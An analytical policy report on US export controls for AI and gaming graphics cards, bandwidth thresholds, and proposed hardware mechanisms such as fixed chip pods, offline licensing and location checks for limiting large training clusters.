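A chip is exempt if it is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and its TPP is below 4,800. A gaming chip at or above 4,800 is controlled, but the seller can use an exception called Notified Advanced Computing instead of applying for a licence. For China, the seller must have a written purchase order and notify the bureau before the first shipment. The government then has 25 days to decide whether the exception applies. The bureau expected about 3,000 notifications a year for gaming chips and less powerful data-centre chips combined.

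The exception excludes military users, and the notice is required only for exports and re-exports. Once a card is in China, its owner can sell it to another Chinese buyer without notifying anyone, as long as the buyer isn't a prohibited user.

The table applies both rules to Nvidia's cards, including some that came out later. "No licence" means only that these chip thresholds don't require one. Sales to blacklisted companies need a licence regardless.

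| Card | TPP | Total link speed, both directions | 2022 rule, for China | 2023 rule, for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 GB/s | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 GB/s | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,800 | 1,028 GB/s | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,800 | 528 GB/s | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,370 | 1,028 GB/s | No licence | No licence |
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | 64 GB/s | No licence | Notification or licence |
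| RTX 4090D | 4,700 | 64 GB/s | No licence | No licence |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 128 GB/s | No licence | Notification or licence |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 128 GB/s | No licence | No licence |

Under the 2022 rule, the RTX 4090 could be exported to China because its links were slow, even though its TPP was above the threshold. The 2023 rule removed the link-speed condition, which brought the card under export controls. The blog longform.social, summarising Nvidia's annual report, lists the RTX 4090 with the A800 and H800 among the products restricted in 2023.

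Nvidia responded with cards that have a TPP just under 4,800. The RTX 4090D, announced in December 2023, has 11 per cent fewer computing cores than the RTX 4090. For the RTX 5090D of early 2025, Nvidia kept all the cores of the RTX 5090 but lowered its rated AI speed by 29 per cent, which puts its TPP at about 4,750. Nvidia chose to sell these versions rather than the originals under the notification exception. It hasn't said why, but a company planning a product for millions of gamers has good reason to avoid a process in which the government can refuse the sale.

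The "designed or marketed" test depends on what the manufacturer intends and advertises. It therefore doesn't cover RTX 4090s and 5090s that Chinese factories rebuild as server cards, because Nvidia designed and sold the originals for games. The GeForce driver licence bans data-centre use, which helps Nvidia show that the cards were meant for games. The bureau knew the test was loose and asked the public how to define such chips more precisely.

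### A request for chips that can't be combined

In section D of the 2023 rule, the bureau returned to the idea of limiting aggregation. It asked for ways to stop controlled chips "from being used in conjunction with large numbers of other such items" to train large models with dangerous capabilities. Chips with such a limit could be exempt from the controls.

The bureau's example was a fixed set, a group of chips that exchange data at high speed only with each other. The product would contain up to 256 AI chips, with fast links among them and no more than 1 GB/s to anything outside in at least one direction. Each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a key held in a tamper-proof part of the chip. The bureau asked for designs that would be hard to get around, with estimates of cost, timing and demand. Researchers have since proposed designs of this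 kind.

A limit of 1 GB/s would stop ordinary data parallelism between sets, because exchanging the gradients of a model with 72 billion parameters would take at least 144 seconds per update in the capped direction. Low-communication training would still be practical. In each 20-minute round of the Covenant-72B run, each group uploaded about 2 GB and downloaded about 32 GB. Even if the limit applied in both directions, these transfers would take about 34 seconds at 1 GB/s, less than 3 per cent of the round.

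Matching 10,000 H100s this way would take about 39 sets of 256. Under Epoch AI's rule for quality loss, training across that many sets needs about twice as much computing, so the cap would roughly double the developer's bill without preventing the run. A smaller set or a lower limit on outside bandwidth would cost the developer more. The bureau didn't explain how it chose either number.

### Bandwidth limits since 2025

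In April 2025 the government restricted the H20, which the 2023 thresholds had allowed. NVIDIA (2025) reported that officials told it on 9 April that it needed a licence to export the chip to China. It also reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the same quarter.

According to Nvidia's stock-market filing that month, the demand also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Published accounts give the thresholds as 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for interconnect and 1,700 GB/s for the two combined. Meeting any one threshold was enough for a chip to be covered. The H20's memory bandwidth is about 4,000 GB/s.

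These limits also affected gaming cards. The RTX 5090D has the same memory bandwidth as the RTX 5090, 1,792 GB/s, so it exceeded the memory bandwidth limit despite its reduced TPP. Later in 2025 Nvidia released a second version for China, with 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB. Its memory bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s is under the limit, and adding its PCIe bandwidth gives 1,472 GB/s, which is under the reported limit for the two combined.

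The US then loosened its export policy. According to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings, President Trump announced in December 2025 that the US would allow sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect in January. Officials now consider applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. As in 2022, officials set the limits around existing products. AMD's MI325X, which the bureau names alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.

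The 2026 rule does not limit interconnect bandwidth, but the exporter has to state the bandwidth, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to confirm it on a sample from each batch. The rule also gives the clearest official definition of interconnect bandwidth so far, as the total transfer rate in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, including the system bus but excluding links to other chips in the same package.

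The RTX 5090 is well below both limits of the 2026 rule, but the rule's conditions are written for data-centre customers. The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay US orders, which would be hard while the card is in short supply. The exporter must also describe the customer's security and how the customer screens remote users, which makes little sense for a gamer.

In November 2026, the US government tightened enforcement again by requiring licences for high-performance chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*, citing Reuters, reports that the rules target smuggling and overseas data centres that sell computing power to Chinese companies.

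The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that US rules still allowed vetted Chinese companies to buy the H200 and H20 but barred the newer Blackwell and Rubin data-centre chips. That article and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* both report that Nvidia had stopped shipping the permitted chips after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter.

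None of these accounts describes a new limit on gaming cards, though the licences for Southeast Asia and Brazil may apply to the fastest ones. In late November, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Has Not Announced a Change to Consumer GPU Allocations for China* (2026) noted only that Nvidia had announced no change in how many consumer cards it allocates to China.

### What number a consumer threshold would need

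An aggregation cap, like the October 2022 rule, lets a manufacturer sell a fast card as long as its links are slow. The 2022 rule let Nvidia sell the H800 at full computing speed, but that doesn't prove that every link threshold fails, because the rule's 600 GB/s limit was generous. In the one-billion-parameter example, slowing two cards fourfold means cutting their exchange to about 0.27 GB/s in each direction, or 0.54 GB/s as the bureau counts it, which is about 1/1,100 of the 2022 threshold.

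No gaming card with a working slot could meet such a low limit if the law counted all of the card's inputs and outputs, as the US rules do. By that measure, the RTX 3090 reaches about 176 GB/s with its NVLink, the RTX 4090 reaches 64 and the RTX 5090 reaches 128. A limit of 150 GB/s would allow today's cards and stop Nvidia from restoring a fast NVLink to them. But a PCIe 6.0 slot carries about 256 GB/s in both directions combined, so a future card with one would exceed the limit even without NVLink.

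The regulator would then have to raise the threshold or exclude the slot's bandwidth. If it excluded that bandwidth, two cards could exchange data through the slot at a nominal 128 GB/s in each direction, more than twice the speed of the RTX 3090's NVLink. A useful law therefore has to count traffic between cards separately from their other traffic.

### How to measure it

A regulator can rely on Nvidia's advertised bandwidth for NVLink but not for P2P, whose speed depends on the driver and the motherboard. It could instead measure an all-reduce on eight cards in the fastest server on the market and record the one-way rate per card. Luo and colleagues got 14.75 GB/s in such a test without P2P and 27.34 GB/s with it, so a limit of 20 GB/s would separate the two.

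The law should also keep the words "programmable to have" and let testers use any public driver, including modified ones. Under that test, the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090 would probably fail, even though Nvidia doesn't support P2P on them, unless Nvidia found a way to block the route in hardware. Independent laboratories could run the tests, as under the 2026 rule, but would have to repeat them for new drivers and faster motherboards.

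Even a perfectly enforced limit of 20 GB/s would do little to slow training. At the speeds Luo and colleagues measured, training with tensor parallelism on eight cards would take about 45 per cent longer than with P2P, and training with data parallelism only a few per cent longer. A much lower limit, such as 1 GB/s, would slow training more, but only if it also covered transfers routed through the computer's main memory, which a card can't easily distinguish from a game's traffic.

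### How designers would build to the limit

Manufacturers tend to design chips just below a limit and make everything the limit doesn't cover as fast as possible. The total processing performance (TPP) of the RTX 4090D is about 2 per cent below the limit, and that of the RTX 5090D about 1 per cent below. When the 2023 rule stopped limiting link bandwidth, the H20 got the full NVLink bandwidth of an H100. A manufacturer under an aggregation cap would likewise focus on memory and computing speed, so that fewer cards could do the same job.

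The 2026 definition leaves out connections inside a package, so a manufacturer could also avoid a cap by putting two processors in one package, joining them at full speed and selling the result as a single card. To prevent this, a cap would need to include a limit on the computing speed of the whole package.

The 2022 definition excluded connections to memory chips, so manufacturers could argue that a link for reading another card's memory didn't count. The 2026 rule deals with this by requiring exporters to count all such traffic in either the memory total or the interconnect total. A law on consumer cards could adopt the same wording, provided it limited both totals.

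Manufacturers can also react faster than governments. Nvidia announced the RTX 4090D about ten weeks after the bureau published the 2023 rule, while the bureau had taken a year to close the gap that let the H800 through. A fixed number in a statute would probably last even longer, like the 80 MB/s entry, so the regulator would need the power to change the threshold with each generation of cards.

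## Counting what the cap misses and whom it hurts

A legal cap would apply only to the cards it defines, and only from the day it takes effect. Anyone assessing a cap should therefore count the hardware it leaves out, such as cards already sold, cards from other makers and professional products that can do the same work. They should also count the people who lawfully use several cards together and would lose speed.

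### Cards already sold

Nvidia doesn't publish sales figures for individual GeForce cards, so an estimate has to start from usage. Steam (2026), Valve's online games store, surveys its users' hardware every month. TechPowerUp gives two figures for the store's monthly users, a confirmed 132 million in 2021 and a later report of more than 220 million. Multiplying each card's share in the survey by these figures gives a range for the number of Steam users who have it.

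| Card | Share of Steam systems, January 2026 | Cards, at 132 million users | Cards, at 220 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 0.41% | 540,000 | 900,000 |
| RTX 4090 | 0.76% | 1.0 million | 1.7 million |
| RTX 5090 | 0.37% | 490,000 | 810,000 |
| All three | 1.54% | 2.0 million | 3.4 million |

A designer can get a cautious minimum by counting only the people online at one moment. GamesMarket's *Average cut for all non-Valve games sold on Steam in 2025* gives Valve's own figure of 42 million people online at peak, which implies about 170,000 RTX 3090s and 320,000 RTX 4090s.

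Nvidia's shipments make the higher range plausible. Shilov's *AMD grabs GPU market share from Nvidia* reports that Nvidia shipped 30.2 million desktop graphics chips in 2024. At that pace, it would have shipped some 60 million during the roughly two years the RTX 4090 was on sale. In the higher range, RTX 4090s would make up roughly 2 to 3 per cent of that total, which is believable for a card that cost $1,599 at launch. The only direct count is an unofficial figure from soon after launch, which TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 sales hit 130,000* repeats from a journalist.

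The survey is noisy. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the share of systems with 16 GB of graphics memory rose by 5.85 percentage points, far more than new purchases could explain. In the survey, 3.85 per cent of systems had 24 GB, although the RTX 3090, the RTX 4090 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX together account for only 1.65 per cent. Cards in servers, studios and Chinese refitting plants don't appear unless someone runs Steam on them, so the true stock could be well above the table's range.

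Some of these cards are already in places that US export rules are meant to keep them out of. About 24 per cent of surveyed systems use Simplified Chinese. If those users own top GeForce cards at the average rate, they have between 490,000 and 810,000 of them. But each card is in a separate computer, so a developer would have to buy them one by one or through dealers.

NVLink is even more common on older cards. The RTX 2070 Super, 2080, 2080 Super and 2080 Ti add up to 1.56 per cent of systems, or between 2.1 and 3.4 million cards. They have only 8 to 11 GB of memory each, so they matter much less for AI.

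Gamers keep cards for years. The RTX 3060 came out in February 2021 and was still the most common card on Steam in October 2025 (Insider Gaming, *Steam's Most Popular GPU Is Over Four Years Old*, 2025) and in July 2026 (PCGamesN, *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec*, 2026). In January 2026, 1.68 per cent of systems still had a GTX 1060, which came out in 2016. If high-end cards last as long, people will be using RTX 3090s until about 2030 and RTX 4090s until about 2032.

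AI developers may retire older cards sooner, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Prices so far are evidence against this. *Two AMD 7900XTX GPUs in a Tinygrad-Based Training Workstation* reports that an RTX 4090 bought earlier for about $2,000 was listed on Amazon for $3,600 in 2025. A cap on new cards would make the old ones even more valuable.

On these figures, a cap would take hold slowly. The RTX 5090 reached 0.37 per cent of systems after about a year on sale. If a cap applied from the next top GeForce card and that card sold equally fast, capped cards would make up a fifth of the top GeForce cards in use after one year and about half after four, assuming nobody threw an old one away. Retirements would speed this up. To match 10,000 H100s, a developer would need 30,000 cards, or about 1 per cent of the existing stock. Matching 100,000 H100s would take between 9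 and 15 per cent, which would be very hard to collect from private owners.

### Cards and computers from other makers

AMD has published code for the feature that Nvidia withholds from GeForce buyers. In May 2022, Errabolu submitted code to the Linux kernel (*drm/amdgpu*) that lets AMD cards exchange data directly over PCIe, known as peer-to-peer (P2P) transfer. According to *HSA kernel driver support for peer-to-peer for AMD GPU devices*, this requires a compatible motherboard chipset and cards whose address window covers their whole memory. Hotz used the same kind of window to restore P2P on the RTX 4090. P2P also fails if one card's window lies at an address too high for the other card to reach, according to Debian's *Troubleshoot BAR access limitation*.

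The developer with the expensive RTX 4090 tried this in 2025 with two RX 7900 XTXs, AMD's top gaming card of 2022. One card worked alone, but using both produced errors because the computer's kernel lacked the P2P option. After the developer switched on a related setting and rebuilt the kernel, AMD's test program showed data moving between the cards. The motherboard gave each card 8 PCIe lanes instead of 16.

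The pair then trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, at 61 steps per second, twice the speed of one card. The RTX 4090, in another computer, ran at 29 steps per second. The developer warned that this was not a scientific benchmark, and the task is too small to tell us much about performance on language models. The RX 7900 XTX has a much lower rated speed, about 123 trillion 16-bit operations per second compared with 330 trillion for the RTX 4090.

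AMD officially supports several of these cards in one machine. Tom's Hardware's *AMD enhances multi-GPU support in latest ROCm update* reports that version 6.1.3 of ROCm, AMD's software for computing on its cards, supports up to four cards, including the RX 7900 XTX. AMD's *mGPU setup and configuration* recommends a full-width PCIe 4.0 slot for each card but says the software also works with only one such slot, at reduced speed. For the newer R9700 workstation card, Gabriel's *AMD CommLibs Tutorial* lists driver support for four cards with 128 GB between them.

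The RX 7900 XTX is in 0.48 per cent of Steam systems, which amounts to between 630,000 and 1.1 million cards. A developer would need about 80,000 of them to match the nominal speed of 10,000 H100s.

Intel also markets multi-card machines. In May 2025 it announced Project Battlematrix, a workstation design with up to eight Arc Pro B60 cards and 192 GB of total memory. Intel's software for running language models on these machines supports direct transfers between cards over PCIe.

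Apple doesn't sell graphics cards, so a cap on cards wouldn't affect it. The CPU and GPU in its chips share one pool of memory, and Apple has sold Mac Studio desktops with up to 512 GB. In December 2025, macOS 26.2 gave Macs with Thunderbolt 5 ports an official way to read each other's memory directly over a cable, at a nominal 10 GB/s in each direction. That is less than a third of what a PCIe 4.0 slot carries, but it connects whole computers. Because Apple added the feature through a software update to machines people already owned, a cap checked only at the time of sale would miss it.

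Chinese makers are the weakest alternative today and the hardest for Washington to regulate. Moore Threads sells a gaming card, the MTT S80, with 16 GB of memory. It advertises a fast link, MTLink, for its data-centre cards but doesn't appear to advertise direct transfers between cards for the S80. Chinese developers have little reason to build clusters from such cards while domestic AI chips exist, even in short supply. A cap on American consumer cards would strengthen the case for improving Chinese ones.

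### Nvidia's own products just above the line

The RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, Nvidia's top workstation card of 2025, has 96 GB of memory, three times as much as the RTX 5090. According to Heise's *NVLink Fusion* (2025), it has no NVLink, so the cards exchange data over PCIe 5.0, which is comparatively slow. But Nvidia supports direct transfers on its professional cards and sells servers built around this one. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Powers the AI Future with NVLink Fusion* (2025) describes a board with eight of the cards and four network chips that also act as PCIe switches. The chips pass data directly between cards and provide eight 800 Gb/s ports to other servers.

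According to figures Huang presented, such a server ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 1.7 times as fast as an H100 server. These are the seller's own numbers, and newer chips explain part of the gain. They still fit the earlier finding that serving depends little on fast links, because the H100 server had NVLink and the newer one didn't.

The DGX Spark is a small desktop computer with 128 GB of memory for AI developers, students and researchers. Nvidia supports linking two through their built-in 200 Gb/s network ports, and advertises the pair for models with up to 405 billion parameters. Nvidia says a single DGX Station, a larger machine, can run models with a trillion parameters.

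| Product | How units exchange data | Does the maker support it? | Would a cap on gaming cards cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | NVLink, in pairs | Yes | No, already sold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 and 5090 | P2P over PCIe, with a modified driver | No | Only cards sold after it starts |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | P2P over PCIe | Yes | No |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | Network link between two computers | Yes | No |
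| AMD RX 7900 XTX | P2P over PCIe on Linux | Several cards: yes. P2P: on compatible systems | Only if the law binds AMD, and only new cards |
| Intel Arc Pro B60 | P2P over PCIe | Yes | No, it's a workstation card |
| Apple Macs with Thunderbolt 5 | Cable between computers | Yes | No |
| Moore Threads MTT S80 | Unclear | Apparently not | Not under US law |

Legislators could close the largest gap by capping professional cards too, but this would overreach by restricting the products that Nvidia tells researchers to buy when they need direct transfers. US officials faced a similar problem in 2023. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a lower limit on computing speed alone would have caught gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips that the government did not want to control.

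### Lawful users who would lose

Nobody seems to have counted the people who use several consumer cards in one computer, and Steam's published survey has no category for them. If one in fifty of the top GeForce cards were in such a machine, with two cards in each, there would be between 20,000 and 34,000 of these machines, several times the 3,750 that a developer would need to match 10,000 H100s. One in fifty is a placeholder, which a regulator could replace by asking card makers, system builders and Valve for data.

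The evidence is better on who these users are than on how many there are. They include the universities and public laboratories that ordered two-slot RTX 3090s, and the antibody company that trained on RTX 4090s.

The developer with two AMD cards is a typical case at the smallest scale. Larger models didn't fit on the developer's RTX 4090, and training on it made the computer unusable for anything else. Renting H100s and A100s for earlier experiments had cost $2,100. Two RX 7900 XTXs and a new power supply cost $2,700, not much more than those rentals.

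How much each group would lose depends on the work and on the strength of the cap:

- **Small laboratories that train models** would lose most. At 0.27 GB/s, the level that makes the two-card example in the earlier estimates four times as slow, two cards need 9.9 seconds for a step that one card finishes in 4.9 seconds. The second card is then worse than useless unless the laboratory changes its method. With four batches per update, two cards would take 17.2 seconds and one card 19.6, so a laboratory would pay for a second card and gain 14 per cent.
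- **People who run open models at home** would lose little if they split the model as a pipeline. A prompt of 20,000 tokens in a model with 70 billion parameters puts about 0.33 GB across each boundary between cards, which takes 1.2 seconds at the capped speed. Tensor parallelism would suffer much more, because it exchanges data in every layer.
- **Rendering studios** can give each card its own frames, and then the cards exchange almost nothing. Studios with scenes too large for one card's memory depend on fast links, which they have already lost on Nvidia's newer professional cards.

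Large developers can assign engineers to recover some of the lost performance, as DeepSeek did with several dozen people. A doctoral student can also use published low-communication methods, but has to find the time to make them work. The cap therefore hurts a laboratory with two cards more than a company with 30,000, although only the company is a plausible target.

### Do gamers lose anything?

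Defenders of a cap can fairly reply that games no longer use several cards. Removing NVLink or blocking P2P doesn't hurt ordinary players, and the most common cards on Steam have never had NVLink. Players might even gain if a cap made the best cards less attractive to AI companies, because more of those cards would be left for gamers at lower prices.

The cap leaves gamers unaffected only if it is limited to routes between cards, and that limit is too weak to matter on a good server. A stronger cap also has to slow the path through main memory, which games use. At 0.27 GB/s, loading 10 GB of textures takes 37 seconds, and filling an RTX 5090's memory with a language model takes about two minutes. Nobody has yet shown how to build a cap that slows training fourfold without affecting gamers.

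The reply also leaves out the people described above. Some are gamers who train models on the same computer, and they lose just as much even though other gamers lose nothing.

### Who would have to agree

IAPS notes that a few US companies dominate the market for consumer graphics chips. If the limit is built into the chip, the United States could reach Nvidia, AMD and Intel with one law. If it is on the circuit board, the many companies that build boards around those chips would also have to comply, and most of the large ones are in Taiwan and elsewhere in Asia. Apple's computers and Nvidia's DGX Spark would need separate rules because their links run between whole machines. A cap on AMD's driver would also have to deal with the P2P code already in the public Linux kernel, which anyone can copy and rebuild.

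Nvidia and AMD are competitors, so an agreement between them to limit multi-GPU scaling might break competition law. A government would probably have to order the cap or give them legal protection.

The Bureau of Industry and Security could require capped versions only for export to China, where its computing limits already led Nvidia to sell special versions of the RTX 4090 and 5090. That would spare laboratories and hobbyists elsewhere, but uncapped cards would stay on sale in every other country and could still reach China. The RTX 5090 has reached Chinese factories in large numbers without being officially on sale there. A worldwide cap would avoid this problem but would also restrict users outside China.

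A cap adopted by Nvidia alone would affect most buyers, because the company shipped about 87 per cent of the desktop graphics chips that it and AMD sold in 2024. Many buyers also depend on Nvidia's software, and the developer who moved to AMD had to work out an undocumented kernel setting without help. But the cap would give AMD and Intel a selling point, and market shares can move quickly. Jon Peddie Research's *PC AIB shipments follow seasonality, show nominal increase for Q4’24* (2025) reports that Nvidia lost 6.3 points in a single quarter, while AMD gained 5 and Intel gained 1.2.

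If only Nvidia applied the cap, AMD could supply a mid-sized cluster without much strain. Matching 10,000 H100s would take 80,000 AMD cards, less than 2 per cent of the 4.42 million desktop graphics chips the company shipped in 2024, the worst result in its history. A frontier cluster would remain difficult, mainly because of the number of cards. Matching 100,000 H100s would take 800,000, or 18 per cent of a year's output across all AMD's models, and a purchase of that size would be hard to hide. A cap applied only by AMD would change almost nothing, since buyers could stay with Nvidia.

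## Comparing the cap with controls built into each card

Many proposals for governing AI through hardware rely on controls built into each chip instead of an aggregation cap. If a cap could do the same job, card owners would not have to use hardware that reports to someone or can be disabled.

### The fixed set

The fixed set, a group of chips with fast links only to each other, appeared in the US government's 2023 request for comments. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues developed the idea in a 2024 working paper for RAND, a US research institute. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews it alongside other hardware controls, drawing on an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

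A fixed set would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer assembles the chips into one unit, called a pod, and gives each chip a secret key that the owner can't read.
2. Each chip stores a list of the other chips in its pod.
3. When the pod starts, the chips check each other. Chip A sends chip B a random number, B signs it with its key, and A confirms that the signature belongs to a chip on its list.
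4. Chips that pass the check exchange data at full speed. All traffic to the outside goes through a slow connection.
5. The chips also test themselves for changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any.

The slow connection is enough for most uses other than joint training. At the 1 GB/s that the government suggested, loading a model with 72 billion parameters takes 144 seconds. The operator does this only once, whereas ordinary data parallelism between pods would add a similar wait to every update. A prompt of 20,000 tokens is about 80 KB, so 12,500 could enter the pod every second. Training data is also small.

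A plain bandwidth cut slows every pair of cards equally, whoever owns them. A fixed set limits the number of chips in a fast group without slowing small groups. If a manufacturer sold consumer cards in matched pairs, a laboratory with one pair would train at full speed, whereas a cut to 0.27 GB/s would make its two cards slower than one. A developer with 30,000 cards would have 15,000 separate pairs, and training across that many groups would take about 6.5 times as much computing, according to Epoch AI's untested rule for quality loss.

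Fixed sets need more redesign than a bandwidth cut because the chips need protected storage for their keys and a way to verify each other at the full speed of the link. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic leaving a chip, so that whoever hands out the decryption keys decides which chips can work together. The H100 already has circuits to encrypt its PCIe traffic, but its NVLink ports would probably need them too. Without such circuits, chips could challenge each other at random moments, which is less secure.

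Replacing broken chips is another problem. If 1 per cent of chips fail each year, a pod of 256 loses two or three. Someone has to be able to authorise the replacements, and an attacker could try to abuse that procedure to add chips.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap that drops the fixed list. Each chip would still check the identity of the chips it connects to, but it would accept any chips up to a maximum number. A regulator could raise or lower that number for a particular owner. This solves the replacement problem, but an attacker might forge an instruction that raises the cap.

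#### The weak point between the sets

An attacker could link fixed pods of chips by compromising one chip in each pod and using it to carry the averaged gradients to other pods. Matching 10,000 H100s takes 39 pods of 256, so 39 altered chips could be enough. If each altered chip had a 50 GB/s network connection, two pods could exchange the gradients of a 72-billion-parameter model in about 3 seconds instead of 144. If every chip required a licence, the attacker would have to alter all 10,000.

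Developers can get around some controls without breaking them by using low-communication training, in which groups of cards rarely synchronise. O'Gara and colleagues expect this method to weaken limits on cluster size most, and to affect licences and location checks less.

#### Why consumer cards fit the design badly

A data-centre pod can have a slow outside connection because little data has to cross it. A consumer card's only data connection to the rest of the computer is its slot, so the same limit there would slow games too.

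The manufacturer could instead check identities only when one card tries to read another's memory, and leave the slot at full speed. The cards would then fall back on host staging, which sends the data through the main processor, as they do today. O'Gara and colleagues list host staging among the possible attacks and suggest adding delay to the PCIe connection to discourage it.

Building a delay into each card would be poorly targeted, because gamers and hobbyists would notice it far more than developers training with data parallelism. If the card delayed every transfer by 1 millisecond, an all-reduce over eight cards, which has 14 rounds, would take 14 milliseconds longer. That is less than 1 per cent of a training step that lasts 2.5 seconds. A game running at 120 frames per second has only 8.3 milliseconds for each frame. Someone running a 27-billion-parameter model on two cards at home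 with tensor parallelism needs about 120 all-reduces per token, so each token would take at least 0.12 seconds longer.

### Offline licensing

A licence limits the chip's own work rather than its connections. It needs a meter that counts the work, a file that permits a certain amount of it, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design by James Petrie, one of their co-authors:

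1. The manufacturer stores an unchangeable device number in the chip, together with the public key of whoever issues the licences. This key lets the chip check a signature but not produce one.
2. The owner asks for a licence. The issuer signs a file containing the device number, a licence number and an amount of work, for example in clock cycles.
3. The owner copies the file to the chip, which checks the signature and both numbers. The device number stops the owner from using the file on another chip, and the licence number stops them from using it twice.
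4. The meter counts the cycles. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner supplies a new licence.

The scheme is called offline because the chip itself never has to connect to a server. Intel already sells something similar in its On Demand service, where customers buy licences that unlock functions in their processors.

Metering separates gamers from training clusters better than one might expect. A licence covering 30 days of continuous work on a card running at 2.4 billion cycles per second would allow about 6.2 × 10¹⁵ cycles. A gamer who plays 10 hours a week would take 72 weeks to use that many. If every owner of a top GeForce card on Steam played that much, together they would need 1.4 to 2.5 million licences a year. A cluster of 30,000 cards running continuously would need 365,000.

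The issuer could therefore see from the totals alone that someone was running a large cluster. To find out who, it would have to know which requests came from the same buyer. A developer could spread the requests over thousands of invented owners, and the issuer could prevent this only by checking people's identities.

A licence could also meter the data a card exchanges, combining the licence with an aggregation cap. O'Gara and colleagues reproduce a list from RAND's paper of things a chip could count, which includes NVLink and PCIe traffic. Unlike a speed limit, a quota on this traffic wouldn't slow a game while it loads.

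But a quota has the same weakness as a bandwidth cap. In the earlier example with one billion parameters on two cards, each card sends 2 GB about every 2.5 seconds, or nearly 70 TB a day. If the cards synchronise every 500 steps, this drops to about 140 GB a day, roughly the size of one of the larger modern games. Counting only outgoing data would help, since games mostly load data onto the card, but it would still count video recordings and the results of scientific work.

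Licensing could arrive sooner than a fixed set because it needs fewer new circuits. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a version delivered as a firmware update, and estimates that existing AI chips with certain fairly common security features could support it within a year. GeForce cards accept only firmware signed by Nvidia, which would help, but they would also need memory the owner can't reset. Otherwise, the owner could erase the record of used licences and reuse them.

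### Location checks and attestation

A location check estimates where a chip is from the time a signal takes to travel. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its own key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the number was sent can't have come from more than 1,000 km away. Using several landmarks narrows down the area where the chip could be.

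A chip's owner can delay its reply to a landmark but can't make the signal travel faster than light does in fibre, apart from small gains through satellite or radio links. A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore and could not answer a landmark there in less than about 26 milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest treating a slow reply as a possible violation. An owner could still cheat by copying the secret key to another device in an approved country, so the check works only if nobody can extract the key.

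The method suits data centres better than homes. If a gamer in Singapore has a connection that adds 30 milliseconds, the reply proves only that the card is within about 3,000 km, which includes Shenzhen. If regulators treated every card that might be in China as smuggled, they would wrongly flag the gamer. Cards that are switched off or offline couldn't reply.

Attestation uses the same kind of key. The chip measures its own firmware, signs the result and sends it to a verifier, who checks the signature. Extended versions could report how much computing a chip has done or which chips it is connected to. Attestation could show that a card is running altered firmware, but it can't stop the card, so someone has to ask for the report and act if it is missing.

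Location checks and attestation therefore rely on the threat of a penalty outside the chip, such as refusing further sales. That threat works against a cloud company that wants to buy again next year, but less well against buyers who get cards through intermediaries, as Chinese buyers of the RTX 5090 do.

### What Congress and Nvidia were doing in late 2026

Congress was close to requiring location checks in December 2026. The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the version passed by the House Foreign Affairs Committee would also make manufacturers report credible information about diverted chips. The Commerce Department would have to study further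 safeguards.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had included the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put it into the final package, according to people familiar with the talks quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act had a good chance of becoming law.

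It would reach consumer cards only if they count as advanced AI chips. If the term follows the US export list, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 would probably qualify, because the list exempts gaming chips only below a TPP of 4,800. They would not qualify if the term means chips designed for data centres.

Politicians have described the aim in both ways. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Representative Brian Mast, defending a related bill on export licences, said he should have no say over chip sales if the issue were "war games on Xbox", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

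Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, however, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Nvidia as saying that the purpose is to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion".

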